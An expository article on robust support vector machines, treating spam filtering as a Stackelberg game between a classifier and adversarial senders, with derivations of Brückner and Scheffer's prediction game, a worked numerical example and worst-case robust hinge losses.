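# Robust support vector machines and the Stackelberg game between learner and attacker

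## Support vector machines, attackers and who moves first

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts things into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. It learns a sorting rule from examples whose class is already known, then applies the rule to new ones. A robust SVM's training problem also includes a model of an attacker who changes the data to defeat the rule. This problem can be set up as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding.

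Email filtering is the usual example. A provider trains a filter on last year's mail, and the filter learns to treat the word "cheap" as strong evidence of spam. When their messages stop arriving, the senders start to write "che4p". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) use this example in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. Ordinary training relies on stationarity, the assumption that the data a classifier meets in use come from the same probability distribution as its training data. Spam senders break that assumption by changing their messages in response to the filter. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, also give the example of credit card fraudsters, who choose amounts and types of shop that won't set off the card companies' alarms.

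Data can shift in response to a classifier even when nobody means harm. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the general phenomenon and gives the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it stops being the fastest. Spam differs because its senders have a purpose, so the provider can try to predict how they will respond.

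The provider can retrain the filter on the new spam, which adds "che4p" to the dictionary, but the senders then move on to another spelling. Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race and give image spam as an example. In 2006 senders began to put their text into pictures, filter designers responded with character recognition, and senders then added random noise to the pictures. Alternatively, the provider can work out the senders' next move before putting the filter into use, which means changing the SVM's training problem.

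### The ordinary SVM

An ordinary SVM is trained as if future data will resemble past data. It represents each message as a list of numbers x, such as a 1 or a 0 for each word in a dictionary, with a label y that is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A linear SVM computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per word and b is a constant, and classifies a message as spam if its score is positive. The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more.

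Many boundaries may separate the same training data. The SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. A point's distance from the boundary is |score| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes the scores but doesn't move the boundary, so we can choose the scale that gives the nearest examples a score of absolute value 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

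Real classes overlap, and then no boundary separates them perfectly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, considered looking for the boundary with the fewest training errors, but that problem is in general NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They penalised the total size of the violations instead. The resulting "soft-margin" problem, in its standard or *primal* form, is

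minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ over w, b and ξ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training example i.

The slack ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of a score of 1 on the correct side of the boundary. The regularisation constant C weights the penalty for these shortfalls. A large C makes the boundary fit the training data closely, while a small C allows more violations so that the margin can be wider.

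At the solution, each slack is as small as the constraints allow, which is max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)), known as the hinge loss. A spam message with a score of 2 has a loss of 0, one with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 even though the filter gets it right, and one with a score of −1 has a loss of 2. The hinge loss is never smaller than the plain count of errors (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise), which makes it a convex stand-in for that count, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a minimiser cannot get stuck at a worse one. The hinge loss has no derivative where y times the score equals 1, which is a problem for methods that need smooth functions. Brückner and Scheffer, among others, train with the smooth logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·score)), in their experiments.

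### The dual problem, support vectors and kernels

The same problem has a second form, the *dual*, with one unknown per training example. To reach it, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each margin constraint and look for the point where the derivatives vanish. The derivative in w gives w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, so the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples. The derivative in b gives Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0, and the derivatives in the slacks cap each αᵢ at C. Substituting all this back leaves

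minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ over α

subject to Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every i.

*Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) states the standard result that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value apart from the sign. Which one to solve depends on their sizes. For example, Brückner and Scheffer draw training samples of 400 messages from an email collection with 541,713 features. An SVM on such a sample has more than half a million unknowns in the primal and 400 in the dual.

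Most of the αᵢ are usually zero. An example on the correct side with a score larger than 1 in absolute value has αᵢ = 0 and contributes nothing to w. An example with αᵢ strictly between 0 and C lies exactly on the margin and can be used to compute b. An example inside the margin or on the wrong side has αᵢ = C. All examples with non-zero weight are commonly called support vectors, but Biggio and colleagues use the term only for those exactly on the margin and call the rest error vectors. Cortes and Vapnik report that in a real problem the support vectors can be as few as 3% of the training data. They also show that, for separable data, the ratio of support vectors to training examples bounds the expected error on new data. An attacker who slightly moves a training example that is well clear of the margin doesn't change the classifier, so any effective tampering has to alter the support vectors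 or create new ones.

Kernels extend the method to curved boundaries. The dual uses the training examples only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ, and the score of a new message, Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b, also uses them only through products. Suppose a function φ maps each message into a larger space of features, where a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one in the original space. Training then needs only the products φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ), and a kernel is a function that calculates them without computing φ. With two inputs, for example, squaring u·v gives the same number as mapping u to (u₁², √2·u₁u₂, u₂²), mapping v the same way, and taking the dot product of the results. This avoids a lot of computation in higher dimensions. Cortes and Vapnik note that a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5 over 200 inputs may call for a feature space with a billion dimensions.

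### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's guide to the terms, distinguishes evasion from poisoning by when the attack happens. In *evasion*, the attacker alters an input to a classifier already in use so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or changes their labels, so that training produces a worse classifier.

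A linear filter scores a message by summing word weights, so a sender who knows the weights w can evade it most directly by dropping the words with the largest positive weights and adding words with strongly negative ones. If the sender could move a message freely in feature space, a message with a score of 2 would have to move at least 2/‖w‖ to reach the boundary. Researchers demonstrated attacks on linear spam filters as early as 2004, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Poisoning requires a way into the training data. A provider who keeps retraining on new mail supplies one, because a message written to evade the filter may later be used to train it.

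The attacker's aim matters as much as the timing. A learner (the person or firm that trains the classifier) who assumes a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, prepares for the most damaging change the attacker could make. Brückner and Scheffer object that this is often too pessimistic. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail, and these goals are not exact opposites. A message that gets past the filter but earns nothing is worthless to its sender. A game like this, where the players' aims only partly conflict, is general-sum. A learner who treats it as zero-sum may give up accuracy to guard against attacks that nobody has a reason to make.

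### Leader and follower

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader and the follower in 1934, in a study of two firms that sell the same good. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, works through this example with a price that falls steadily as total output rises. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one firm can commit first, knowing how the other will respond, it produces 50% more, its profit rises by 12.5%, and its rival's profit falls by about 44%.

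A smaller game shows the mechanism. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the following payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A leader who knows how the follower will respond plays Down, even though Up pays the leader one unit more whichever column the follower picks. The follower moves second and chooses a *best response*, the reply that serves the follower best given the leader's move. The best response to Up is Left, which gives the leader 1, while the best response to Down is Right, which gives the leader 2. The commitment has to be binding because once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would gain by switching to Up, and a follower who expected the switch would play Left.

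Learners and attackers seldom have only two options, but the same reasoning applies. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) gives an example in which the leader chooses a number α to minimize 7α + β², and the follower then chooses β to minimize 3(β − α)². The follower's best response is β = α, so the leader minimizes 7α + α², which is lowest at α = −3.5. A leader who treated β as fixed would lower α without limit, because only the term 7α would depend on α.

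In the spam game the learner moves first, because senders can probe the filter in service before they write their next template. A few papers let the attacker commit first, but Brückner and Scheffer point out that the learner then already knows how the data will change and only has to solve an ordinary training problem. To predict the attacker's reply, a learner that moves first must know what the attacker wants and what changes cost it, an assumption that Naveiro and Ríos Insua call common knowledge. Spam senders don't publish this information, so in practice the learner has to guess it.

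The order of moves does not always matter. In a zero-sum game whose players may randomise over a finite list of moves, a leader does exactly as well as a player who moves at the same time as the opponent. Conitzer traces this result to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In general-sum games, however, committing first can give the leader an advantage.

### Bi-level problems and why they are hard

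Written as mathematics, the leader's task is a bi-level problem, an optimisation problem with a second one among its constraints:

minimise F(u, v) over u

subject to v being a minimiser of f(u, v′) over all permitted replies v′.

Here the leader chooses u to minimize F, and the follower replies with v to minimize f. For an SVM made robust against evasion, u is the classifier's weights and v is the data as changed by the attacker. If several replies are equally good for the follower, the problem is incomplete until we specify which one the follower picks.

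Such problems are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even when both costs and all constraints are linear, although either half alone would be an easy linear program. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, credit the first proof to Jeroslow and note a later one that covers the case where the follower's aim is the exact opposite of the leader's. They prove that the problem remains NP-hard when the leader controls only a single number between 0 and 1. In their construction, the follower's reply gives the digits of that number, so as the leader varies it from 0 to 1, the reply runs through every true-or-false assignment to a list of variables. The leader's choice of one number therefore amounts to a search through all the assignments. The problem is tractable if the number of follower variables is fixed, but a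 spam sender's variables are all the features of all the messages. If the follower's problem is not convex, even computing the reply to one given choice can be NP-hard, as it is for the quadratic costs in *On solving integer bilevel optimization problems* (2026).

The other problem is that the follower's best reply can jump. In an example from Salas, the leader picks x to minimise |x| + y, and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The follower's best reply is 0 for any negative x and 1 for any positive x. The leader's loss is therefore close to 0 just to the left of x = 0 and close to 1 just to the right, although both players' formulas are continuous. A method that improves the classifier by small steps along a slope has no slope to follow across such a jump. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that perfectly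 smooth losses on both levels can still give the leader an almost arbitrarily jagged problem. They also identify a favourable case, in which the follower's loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. There is then one best reply, and it varies smoothly with the leader's choice. Brückner and Scheffer meet these conditions in their prediction game by giving the attacker a smooth convex loss and a quadratic penalty for changing the data, and by letting the attacker move each message anywhere in feature space, although a real email either contains a word or does not.

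## The Stackelberg prediction game

Brückner and Scheffer call their model the Stackelberg prediction game and show how to reduce its bi-level problem to a single level. The learner leads by publishing a weight vector w. The follower, called the data generator, sees w and decides how future mail will differ from past mail. The data generator stands for everyone who sends mail, including honest senders, since they also lose something when the filter blocks their messages. Most of the changes come from spam senders, so "attacker" is a fair name for the whole group.

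Real filters and senders interact repeatedly, but the model covers only one round. Brückner (2012) defends this choice in his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*. Spam senders typically rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and want a profit from each campaign. A provider can't let its filter do badly this month to learn something useful for next year. Neither side has much reason to do badly in one round for the sake of later ones, so Brückner treats the contest as a series of separate games, each starting from the mail the last one produced.

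### The two cost functions

The learner has no future mail to train on. The model therefore applies the attacker's changes to the training messages and uses the result as a stand-in. Training message i has features xᵢ and label yᵢ, with +1 for spam. The attacker moves it to zᵢ and can't change its label. The learner's cost is

Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

and the attacker's cost is

Σᵢ aᵢ m(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

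where n is the number of training messages. The learner's loss ℓ can be the hinge loss or the logistic loss. The second term is the SVM's usual penalty on long weight vectors, and λ sets its strength. The attacker has a separate loss m, which need not be the opposite of ℓ. The weights cᵢ and aᵢ are positive, each set adds up to 1, and they record how much each message matters to each player. A provider may lose a customer by blocking an invoice, for example, while a missed spam message costs it only some storage and processing.

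The last term, the transformation cost, is ρ/2 times the average squared distance that the messages move. If a message is a list of ones and zeros, the squared distance is the number of words that the sender adds or deletes. Replacing "cheap" with "che4p" counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition. ρ is smaller for a sender who can say the same thing in many ways than for one who can't alter much without spoiling the sales pitch.

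Neither player can minimise a cost alone, because each cost depends on both w and the moved messages. Write R(w) for the set of the attacker's best responses to w. The learner then solves

minimise, over w, the maximum of the learner's cost over all z in R(w).

When several responses suit the attacker equally well, taking the maximum means the learner assumes the most harmful one. Such ties need a different method, which a later section describes. The maximum covers only the attacker's best responses, whereas a worst-case calculation would cover every possible change to the mail.

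### Why the attacker has one best reply

A common way to solve a bi-level problem is to replace the follower's problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at a constrained minimum. Brückner and Scheffer point out that these methods handle only small problems and don't necessarily reach even a local optimum. Most of the difficulty comes from the constraints on the attacker. If every zᵢ has to be a real message, the attacker's best reply can jump as w changes. Without those constraints, the KKT conditions only require the gradient of the attacker's cost to be zero.

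Their theorem therefore assumes that the attacker can move a message to any point in the feature space. It also assumes that the attacker's loss m is convex in the score and has a continuous derivative.

Fix w. Each message has its own terms in the attacker's cost, so the attacker faces n separate problems:

minimise aᵢ m(w·z, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n)‖z − xᵢ‖² over all z.

The first term is convex in z, because m is convex and the score w·z is linear in z. The second term is strongly convex, so their sum is also strongly convex and has exactly one minimiser.

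At the minimiser the gradient is zero. With m′ for the derivative of m with respect to the score, this means

aᵢ m′(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) w + (ρ/n)(zᵢ − xᵢ) = 0.

Rearranging gives

zᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢ w, with τᵢ = −(n aᵢ/ρ) m′(w·zᵢ, yᵢ).

Every message therefore moves along w, at right angles to the decision boundary. Any movement parallel to the boundary would add to the attacker's penalty without changing the score. The only unknown left in the reply is the number τᵢ, which determines how far message i moves and in which direction.

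The formula for τᵢ still contains zᵢ. But the new score is w·zᵢ = w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², and putting that in leaves one equation in one unknown:

τᵢ + (n aᵢ/ρ) m′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) = 0.

The derivative of a convex function never decreases, so the left-hand side rises steadily with τᵢ and crosses zero exactly once.

The learner can now replace the attacker's whole problem with these n equations. The maximum over best responses drops out as well. Two different emails may have the same features, for instance if they contain the same words in a different order, but they then get the same score and cost the learner the same amount. What remains is the single-level problem

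minimise Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over w and τ

subject to the equation above for every i.

With 400 training messages and the 541,713 word features of the email collection mentioned earlier, the attacker's reply consists of about 217 million numbers, which the theorem replaces with 400. If m also has a continuous second derivative, each τᵢ varies smoothly with w, so the learner's objective no longer jumps when the filter changes slightly. The problem can still be hard to solve because the products τᵢ‖w‖² generally make it non-convex.

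### What the theorem assumes

Brückner assumes that the learner moves first with full knowledge of both players' costs and options, that the attacker sees w exactly, and that both players minimise their own costs. The learner must therefore know ρ, which Brückner and Scheffer choose by cross-validation, training on part of the old mail and testing on the rest. None of this mail was written in reply to the new filter, so cross-validation can't directly measure how far senders will go to evade it.

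The theorem also assumes an unrestricted feature space. The function φ that turns a message into features has to be surjective, so that every point in the feature space is the image of some message. Features that can only be 0 or 1 don't meet this condition. The theorem's attacker changes every word in proportion to its weight, and might remove 0.3 of "cheap" while adding 0.02 of "meeting". A real sender can't change a fraction of a word, and would probably start with the few words that matter most. The quadratic cost further encourages the model's attacker to make many small edits instead of a few large ones, because changing one feature by 1 costs as much as changing four features by a half each.

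Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, object to this part of the model. They leave the data in its original features and have the attacker choose the probability distribution that generates new messages. They also drop the convexity requirement, and with it the guarantee of a single best reply. In their tests, their classifiers predicted later spam and fake reviews more accurately than the 2011 model did. The theorem's conditions are therefore best seen as restrictions accepted so that standard software can solve the problem.

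### Kernels

The single-level problem uses the features only through the scores w·φ(xᵢ) and the squared length ‖w‖². Brückner and Scheffer therefore write w as a weighted sum of the training messages, w = Σⱼ ωⱼ φ(xⱼ), as in the dual form of an ordinary SVM. With a kernel k, both quantities follow without any explicit features:

w·φ(xᵢ) = Σⱼ ωⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) and ‖w‖² = Σⱼ Σₗ ωⱼ ωₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ).

The unknowns are now the n weights ωⱼ and the n shifts τᵢ, however large the feature space is.

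They justify the weighted sum by the representer theorem, a standard result about kernel methods. The usual argument is that any part of w at right angles to all the training messages adds to the penalty without changing their scores. That argument has a gap here, because ‖w‖² also determines how far the attacker moves the scores. Suppose the only training message is legitimate and all its features are zero. Every weighted sum of the training data is then w = 0, which gives a hinge loss of 1. If the attacker wants low scores, any other w leads the attacker to lower the message's score, which reduces the loss. When λ is small, this reduction is larger than the added penalty. Requiring w to be a weighted sum is therefore an extra restriction in some cases, although a convenient one.

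Training is often faster if explicit features are built from the kernel first. The kernel PCA map gives each training message n coordinates whose dot products equal the kernel values. Brückner and Scheffer trained in the original features, with the kernel formulas, and with this map. All three gave the same solution, and the map was generally the fastest for samples of reasonable size.

Kernels make it harder to defend the assumption that the attacker can move a message anywhere in feature space. *Preimage problem in kernel-based machine learning* notes that only a few points in a kernel's feature space correspond to any actual input. For example, the popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), gives k(x, x) = 1 for every x, so all real messages lie at distance 1 from the origin. A shift along w usually moves a message off that sphere, to a point that corresponds to no message. Brückner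 and Scheffer reply that the learner needs only the classifier and never has to reconstruct the moved messages. That settles the computational question, but the learner still trains the classifier against shifts that no sender could make.

### An attacker who wants low scores

The simplest attacker has a linear loss, m(s, y) = s, where s is the score. This loss suits a sender who cares only about delivery, if delivery becomes less likely as the score rises. Its derivative m′ is 1 at every score, so with equal weights aᵢ = 1/n, the equation for the shift gives τᵢ = −1/ρ. Every message therefore moves by −w/ρ, and every score falls by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ.

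Now let the learner use the hinge loss. Brückner and Scheffer's score is w·x alone, without the constant b, but b can be added without affecting the proof, because the attacker has no way to change it. In the notation used earlier for the ordinary SVM, the learner's problem becomes

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ over w, b and ξ

subject to

w·xᵢ + b ≥ 1 + κ − ξᵢ for spam,

w·xᵢ + b ≤ −(1 − κ) + ξᵢ for legitimate mail,

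ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, with κ = ‖w‖²/ρ.

An ordinary SVM requires a score of at least 1 on the correct side from both classes. Here spam needs a score of 1 + κ, because the attacker will lower it by κ, while legitimate mail needs only 1 − κ on its side. If κ is 0.5, a spam message has to score at least 1.5 to avoid a penalty, and a legitimate one has to score −0.5 or lower. As ρ grows, the attacker is penalized more heavily for changing messages, so κ goes to zero and the problem reduces to the ordinary SVM.

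The constraints for spam are easier to handle than those for legitimate mail. The spam constraint can be written as ‖w‖²/ρ ≤ w·xᵢ + b − 1 + ξᵢ, which keeps a convex function below a linear one, so the permitted values of w, b and ξᵢ form a convex set. The constraint for legitimate mail instead keeps ‖w‖²/ρ above a linear function. The permitted values then lie outside a bowl, and they don't form a convex set because a straight line between two of them can pass through its inside. If the attacker moves only spam, the legitimate messages keep the ordinary SVM's linear constraints. The whole problem is then convex, and any local minimum gives the best classifier. The theorem allows this case, since m may depend on the label and can be zero for legitimate mail.

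### When the result is only a moved threshold

The game has a second easy case, in which every message shifts by −w/ρ and b is free and carries no penalty. If b′ = b − ‖w‖²/ρ, message i has the score w·xᵢ + b′ after the attack. Each pair (w, b) corresponds to exactly one pair (w, b′), and the penalty ½‖w‖² is the same for both. The learner's problem in w and b′ is therefore the ordinary SVM's problem, with the same C. The learner can train an ordinary SVM, keep its w, and add ‖w‖²/ρ to its constant, which changes only the threshold.

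Li and Shawe-Taylor (2003), in *The SVM With Uneven Margins And Chinese Document Categorisation*, proved a more general version eight years before the prediction game. They fixed the ratio of the two margins in advance and showed that the solution is an ordinary SVM with a different constant, up to a scale factor that doesn't affect any decision. They wanted to recognise news topics with very few examples, not to defend against attackers. With so few examples, an ordinary SVM tends to put the boundary too close to the rare class.

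They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged documents that belong to the topic) and recall (the share of the topic's documents that get flagged). On the 30 smallest topics in a standard collection of English news stories, the ordinary SVM scored 0.000, an ordinary SVM with its threshold tuned by cross-validation scored 0.462, and the uneven-margin SVM scored 0.484. Over all 90 topics, the scores were 0.401, 0.644 and 0.650, in the same order. Tuning the threshold gave nearly all of the benefit, as one would expect from the theorem.

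The equivalence depends on b being free. Brückner and Scheffer's own version has no b, so the offset has to come from w alone, through ‖w‖²/ρ. Adding a feature that always equals 1 doesn't fully fix this. Its weight would act as a constant, but the learner's objective would penalize that weight, and the attacker in the model could alter the feature.

The equivalence also depends on all mail shifting together, but senders of legitimate mail have little reason to change it. With one feature, a spam message at +1 and a legitimate one at −1, the ordinary SVM has w = 1 and b = 0. If ρ = 0.8, a learner who expects everything to shift adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 to b. If the legitimate message stays where it is, its score is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and the filter blocks it.

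### A worked example in which only spam moves

We keep these two messages and ρ = 0.8, but let only the spam move, and we ignore the penalty on w to keep the arithmetic simple. Against the ordinary SVM, the spam moves by −w/ρ = −1.25, from 1 to −0.25. Its score is then −0.25, so the filter lets it through. Its hinge loss is 1.25 and the legitimate message's is 0.

A learner who expects the move can do better. For a general w and b, the spam's score after the attack is w + b − 1.25w², and the legitimate message's score is −w + b. While neither message has more than the score it needs for zero loss, the two hinge losses add up to

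(1 − w − b + 1.25w²) + (1 − w + b) = 2 − 2w + 1.25w².

The constant b cancels. The sum has derivative −2 + 2.5w, so it reaches its minimum of 1.2 at w = 0.8. Since the hinge loss is never below the linear expressions in the brackets, no choice of w and b gives a value below 1.2.

At w = 0.8 the spam moves by exactly −1 and lands at 0, where its score is b. The legitimate message's score is b − 0.8. Both brackets are nonnegative when b is between −0.2 and 1.0, so every b in that range gives the same total hinge loss, 1.2, and is optimal. Within this range, however, a b below 0 lets the spam through, and a b above 0.8 blocks the legitimate message. The midpoint, b = 0.4, classifies both correctly.

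| | Ordinary SVM (w = 1, b = 0) | Game's solution (w = 0.8, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the spam after the attack | −0.25 | 0 |
| Score of the moved spam | −0.25 | 0.4 |
| Score of the legitimate message | −1 | −0.4 |
| Hinge loss on the spam | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| Hinge loss on the legitimate message | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total hinge loss | 1.25 | 1.2 |

The total loss falls by only 4%, although the filter now catches the spam. Most of this improvement comes from the threshold. With w kept at 1 and b raised to 0.625, the filter would also classify both messages correctly, at a total loss of 1.25. Unlike a higher threshold, the smaller weight reduces the attacker's gain from each unit of movement, so the spam moves 1 instead of 1.25 and ends up further from the legitimate message.

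This benefit depends on a questionable feature of the linear loss. Rescaling w and b together doesn't move the boundary, so a sender who cares only whether a message gets through should react the same way before and after. The model's attacker reacts to the size of the score, and moves half as far when the learner halves w. Only the hinge loss, which penalizes margins below 1, stops the learner from shrinking all the scores to make the attacker move less. The smaller weight is useful if a lower score improves the chance of delivery, for example because receiving servers set different thresholds. If all the servers block at zero, the predicted reaction is wrong.

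### The logistic attacker

A linear attacker works just as hard on a message that is sure to arrive as on one that is sure to be blocked. Brückner and Scheffer's third version of the game uses the logistic loss, m(s, y) = log(1 + eˢ), which is close to zero for very negative scores and rises almost in a straight line for large positive ones. (Their first version has a worst-case attacker. It falls outside the theorem, because the negative of a convex loss isn't convex unless the loss is linear.) The derivative of the logistic loss is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a number between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the shift satisfies

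τᵢ = −(1/ρ) / (1 + exp(−w·xᵢ − τᵢ‖w‖²)).

A message with a high score moves by almost the full −w/ρ of the linear case, and a message with a very low score hardly moves. τᵢ has no closed form, but it is the single root of its equation and is easy to compute numerically. In the example with w = 1, b = 0 and ρ = 0.8, the spam moves from 1 to about 0.29, and the ordinary SVM still classifies it as spam. The linear attacker moved it further, to −0.25, because the logistic attacker gains less from each further reduction in the score. The legitimate message moves only from −1 to about −1.27.

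Honest senders appear in the model mainly through this effect. They and the provider both want their mail to get low scores, and most of it already does. In one of Brückner and Scheffer's email tests, with ρ = 16, the average spam message gained the equivalent of 9.9 words and lost 11.6, while the average legitimate message gained 0.3 and lost 0.3.

### Solving the logistic game

The learner now has a smooth objective and n smooth equations, and can use sequential quadratic programming (SQP), a standard method for problems with curved constraints. Write q(w, τ) for the learner's objective and uᵢ(w, τ) = 0 for the equation that fixes τᵢ. Attaching a multiplier αᵢ to each equation gives the Lagrangian

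L(w, τ, α) = q(w, τ) − Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ(w, τ).

At a solution, the derivatives of L with respect to w, τ and α are all zero. The last of these conditions simply repeats that the equations hold. SQP looks for such a point with Newton's method, as Brückner sets out:

1. Start from a guess for w, τ and α.
2. Calculate the first derivatives ∇L and the second derivatives ∇²L at the current point.
3. Solve the linear system ∇²L · d = −∇L for the step d.
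4. Add d to the current point, and repeat from step 2 until the steps become negligible.

Step 3 is equivalent to minimising a quadratic approximation of the problem under linear approximations of its constraints, hence the method's name.

Newton's method needs second derivatives of everything in L, so the learner's loss ℓ must have two continuous derivatives. The attacker's loss m needs three, because the equations uᵢ already contain its first derivative. The logistic loss has derivatives of every order. The hinge loss has a corner, so this method can't train a robust SVM in the strict sense. Brückner describes two smoothed substitutes. The Huber loss rounds off the hinge's corner with a piece of a parabola, but has only one continuous derivative. His own trigonometric loss uses a piece of a cosine instead and has two. But its bend is at a score of 0, so unlike the hinge loss, it doesn't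 require a score of 1.

Brückner and Scheffer trained with the logistic loss even against the linear attacker, so the classifiers they tested are, strictly speaking, robust forms of logistic regression. With the hinge loss instead, the linear game becomes the uneven-margin SVM. For the game with the logistic attacker, they used Ipopt, a general-purpose solver that uses an interior-point method, a different technique for the same class of problems.

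Both techniques look for a point where the first derivatives of the Lagrangian are zero. The logistic game isn't convex in w and τ together, so such a point may be only a local optimum, and a different starting guess may lead to a different filter. To guarantee the best filter, the learner has to change the losses. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, find the global optimum when both players have squared loss.

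## Worst-case attackers and the robust SVM

Solving the logistic game may give the learner a filter that is only locally optimal. The learner can avoid this by assuming the worst case, in which the attacker maximises the learner's loss. The game then becomes a min-max problem. With the hinge loss and a fixed limit on the attacker's changes, this problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global.

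### When the attacker's gain is the learner's loss

Brückner and Scheffer obtain this case from their own game by setting the attacker's loss to m = −ℓ and giving both players the same weights. If those weights are all 1/n, the attacker's problem for message i is

maximise ℓ(w·z, yᵢ) − (ρ/2)‖z − xᵢ‖² over z.

The 2011 theorem no longer applies, because −ℓ is not convex, and the attacker may no longer have a single best reply. Suppose the learner uses the hinge loss and a spam message has a score s above 1. If the attacker leaves the message alone, the net gain is zero. The best alternative is to move it a distance ‖w‖/ρ towards the boundary, which lowers the score by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ, as with the linear attacker, and gives a net gain of 1 − s + κ/2. The attacker therefore moves the message only if s is below 1 + κ/2. With κ = 1, a message with a score of 1.49 drops to 0.49 and gives the learner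 a loss of 0.51, while a message with a score of 1.51 stays where it is and gives no loss. At 1.5 the two replies tie, and a tiny change in w can make the learner's loss jump.

Brückner and Scheffer then replace the penalty with a limit. The attacker may move message i anywhere within a permitted set Zᵢ for free, but not outside it. With the constant b included, the learner's problem is

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ maxₖ ℓ(w·z + b, yᵢ) over w and b, where maxₖ runs over all z in Zᵢ.

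The attacker's reply may still jump from one end of the set to the other, but this no longer matters because the learner only needs the maximum loss, and tied replies give the same loss. The maximum loss is convex in w and b because the loss is convex in w and b for each fixed z, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

Brückner and Scheffer treat the limit as equivalent to the penalty, with an adjusted constant. But that constant would have to change with w, because the penalised attacker moves a message by ‖w‖/ρ, which grows with the weights, while the limit is fixed. The two versions can therefore lead to different filters.

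Neural network researchers call the same approach adversarial training. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022), the leader chooses the network's weights from a bounded range, and the follower chooses a change of size at most ε for every input. The paper proves that this zero-sum game has a Stackelberg equilibrium, and that the leader's equilibrium weights solve the adversarial training problem. But a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so finding that solution is much harder than for an SVM.

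### The robust hinge loss

Suppose the attacker can add any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε to a message, for some way of measuring size. The hinge loss never rises as y times the score rises, so the attacker makes y(w·δ) as small as possible. The most that a change of size 1 can alter the score is called the *dual norm* of w:

‖w‖∗ = the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

A change of size ε can therefore lower y times the score by ε‖w‖∗ and no more. Putting this into the hinge loss gives the robust hinge loss,

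max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖∗).

The inner maximisation has disappeared. The dual norm depends on how we measure the attacker's changes. The last column of this table shows the effect on a filter with 100 words, each weighted 0.1, when ε = 0.5.

| Limit on the attacker | Dual norm | Worst change | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most ε | Euclidean length of w | Straight towards the boundary | 0.5 |
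| Each feature by at most ε (ℓ∞) | Sum of the absolute weights (ℓ₁) | Every feature by ε | 5 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most ε (ℓ₁) | Largest absolute weight (ℓ∞) | All on one feature with the largest weight | 0.05 |

In the soft-margin problem, the constraint for example i becomes

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖∗ − ξᵢ.

The robust SVM requires a wider margin for both classes, because a worst-case attacker also disguises legitimate mail as spam. The linear attacker in the prediction game widened the margin for spam but narrowed it for legitimate mail. With the ℓ∞ limit, adding one variable per feature turns the absolute values into linear constraints, giving a quadratic program like the ordinary SVM's. The Euclidean limit gives a second-order cone program, which is also convex and can be solved with standard software.

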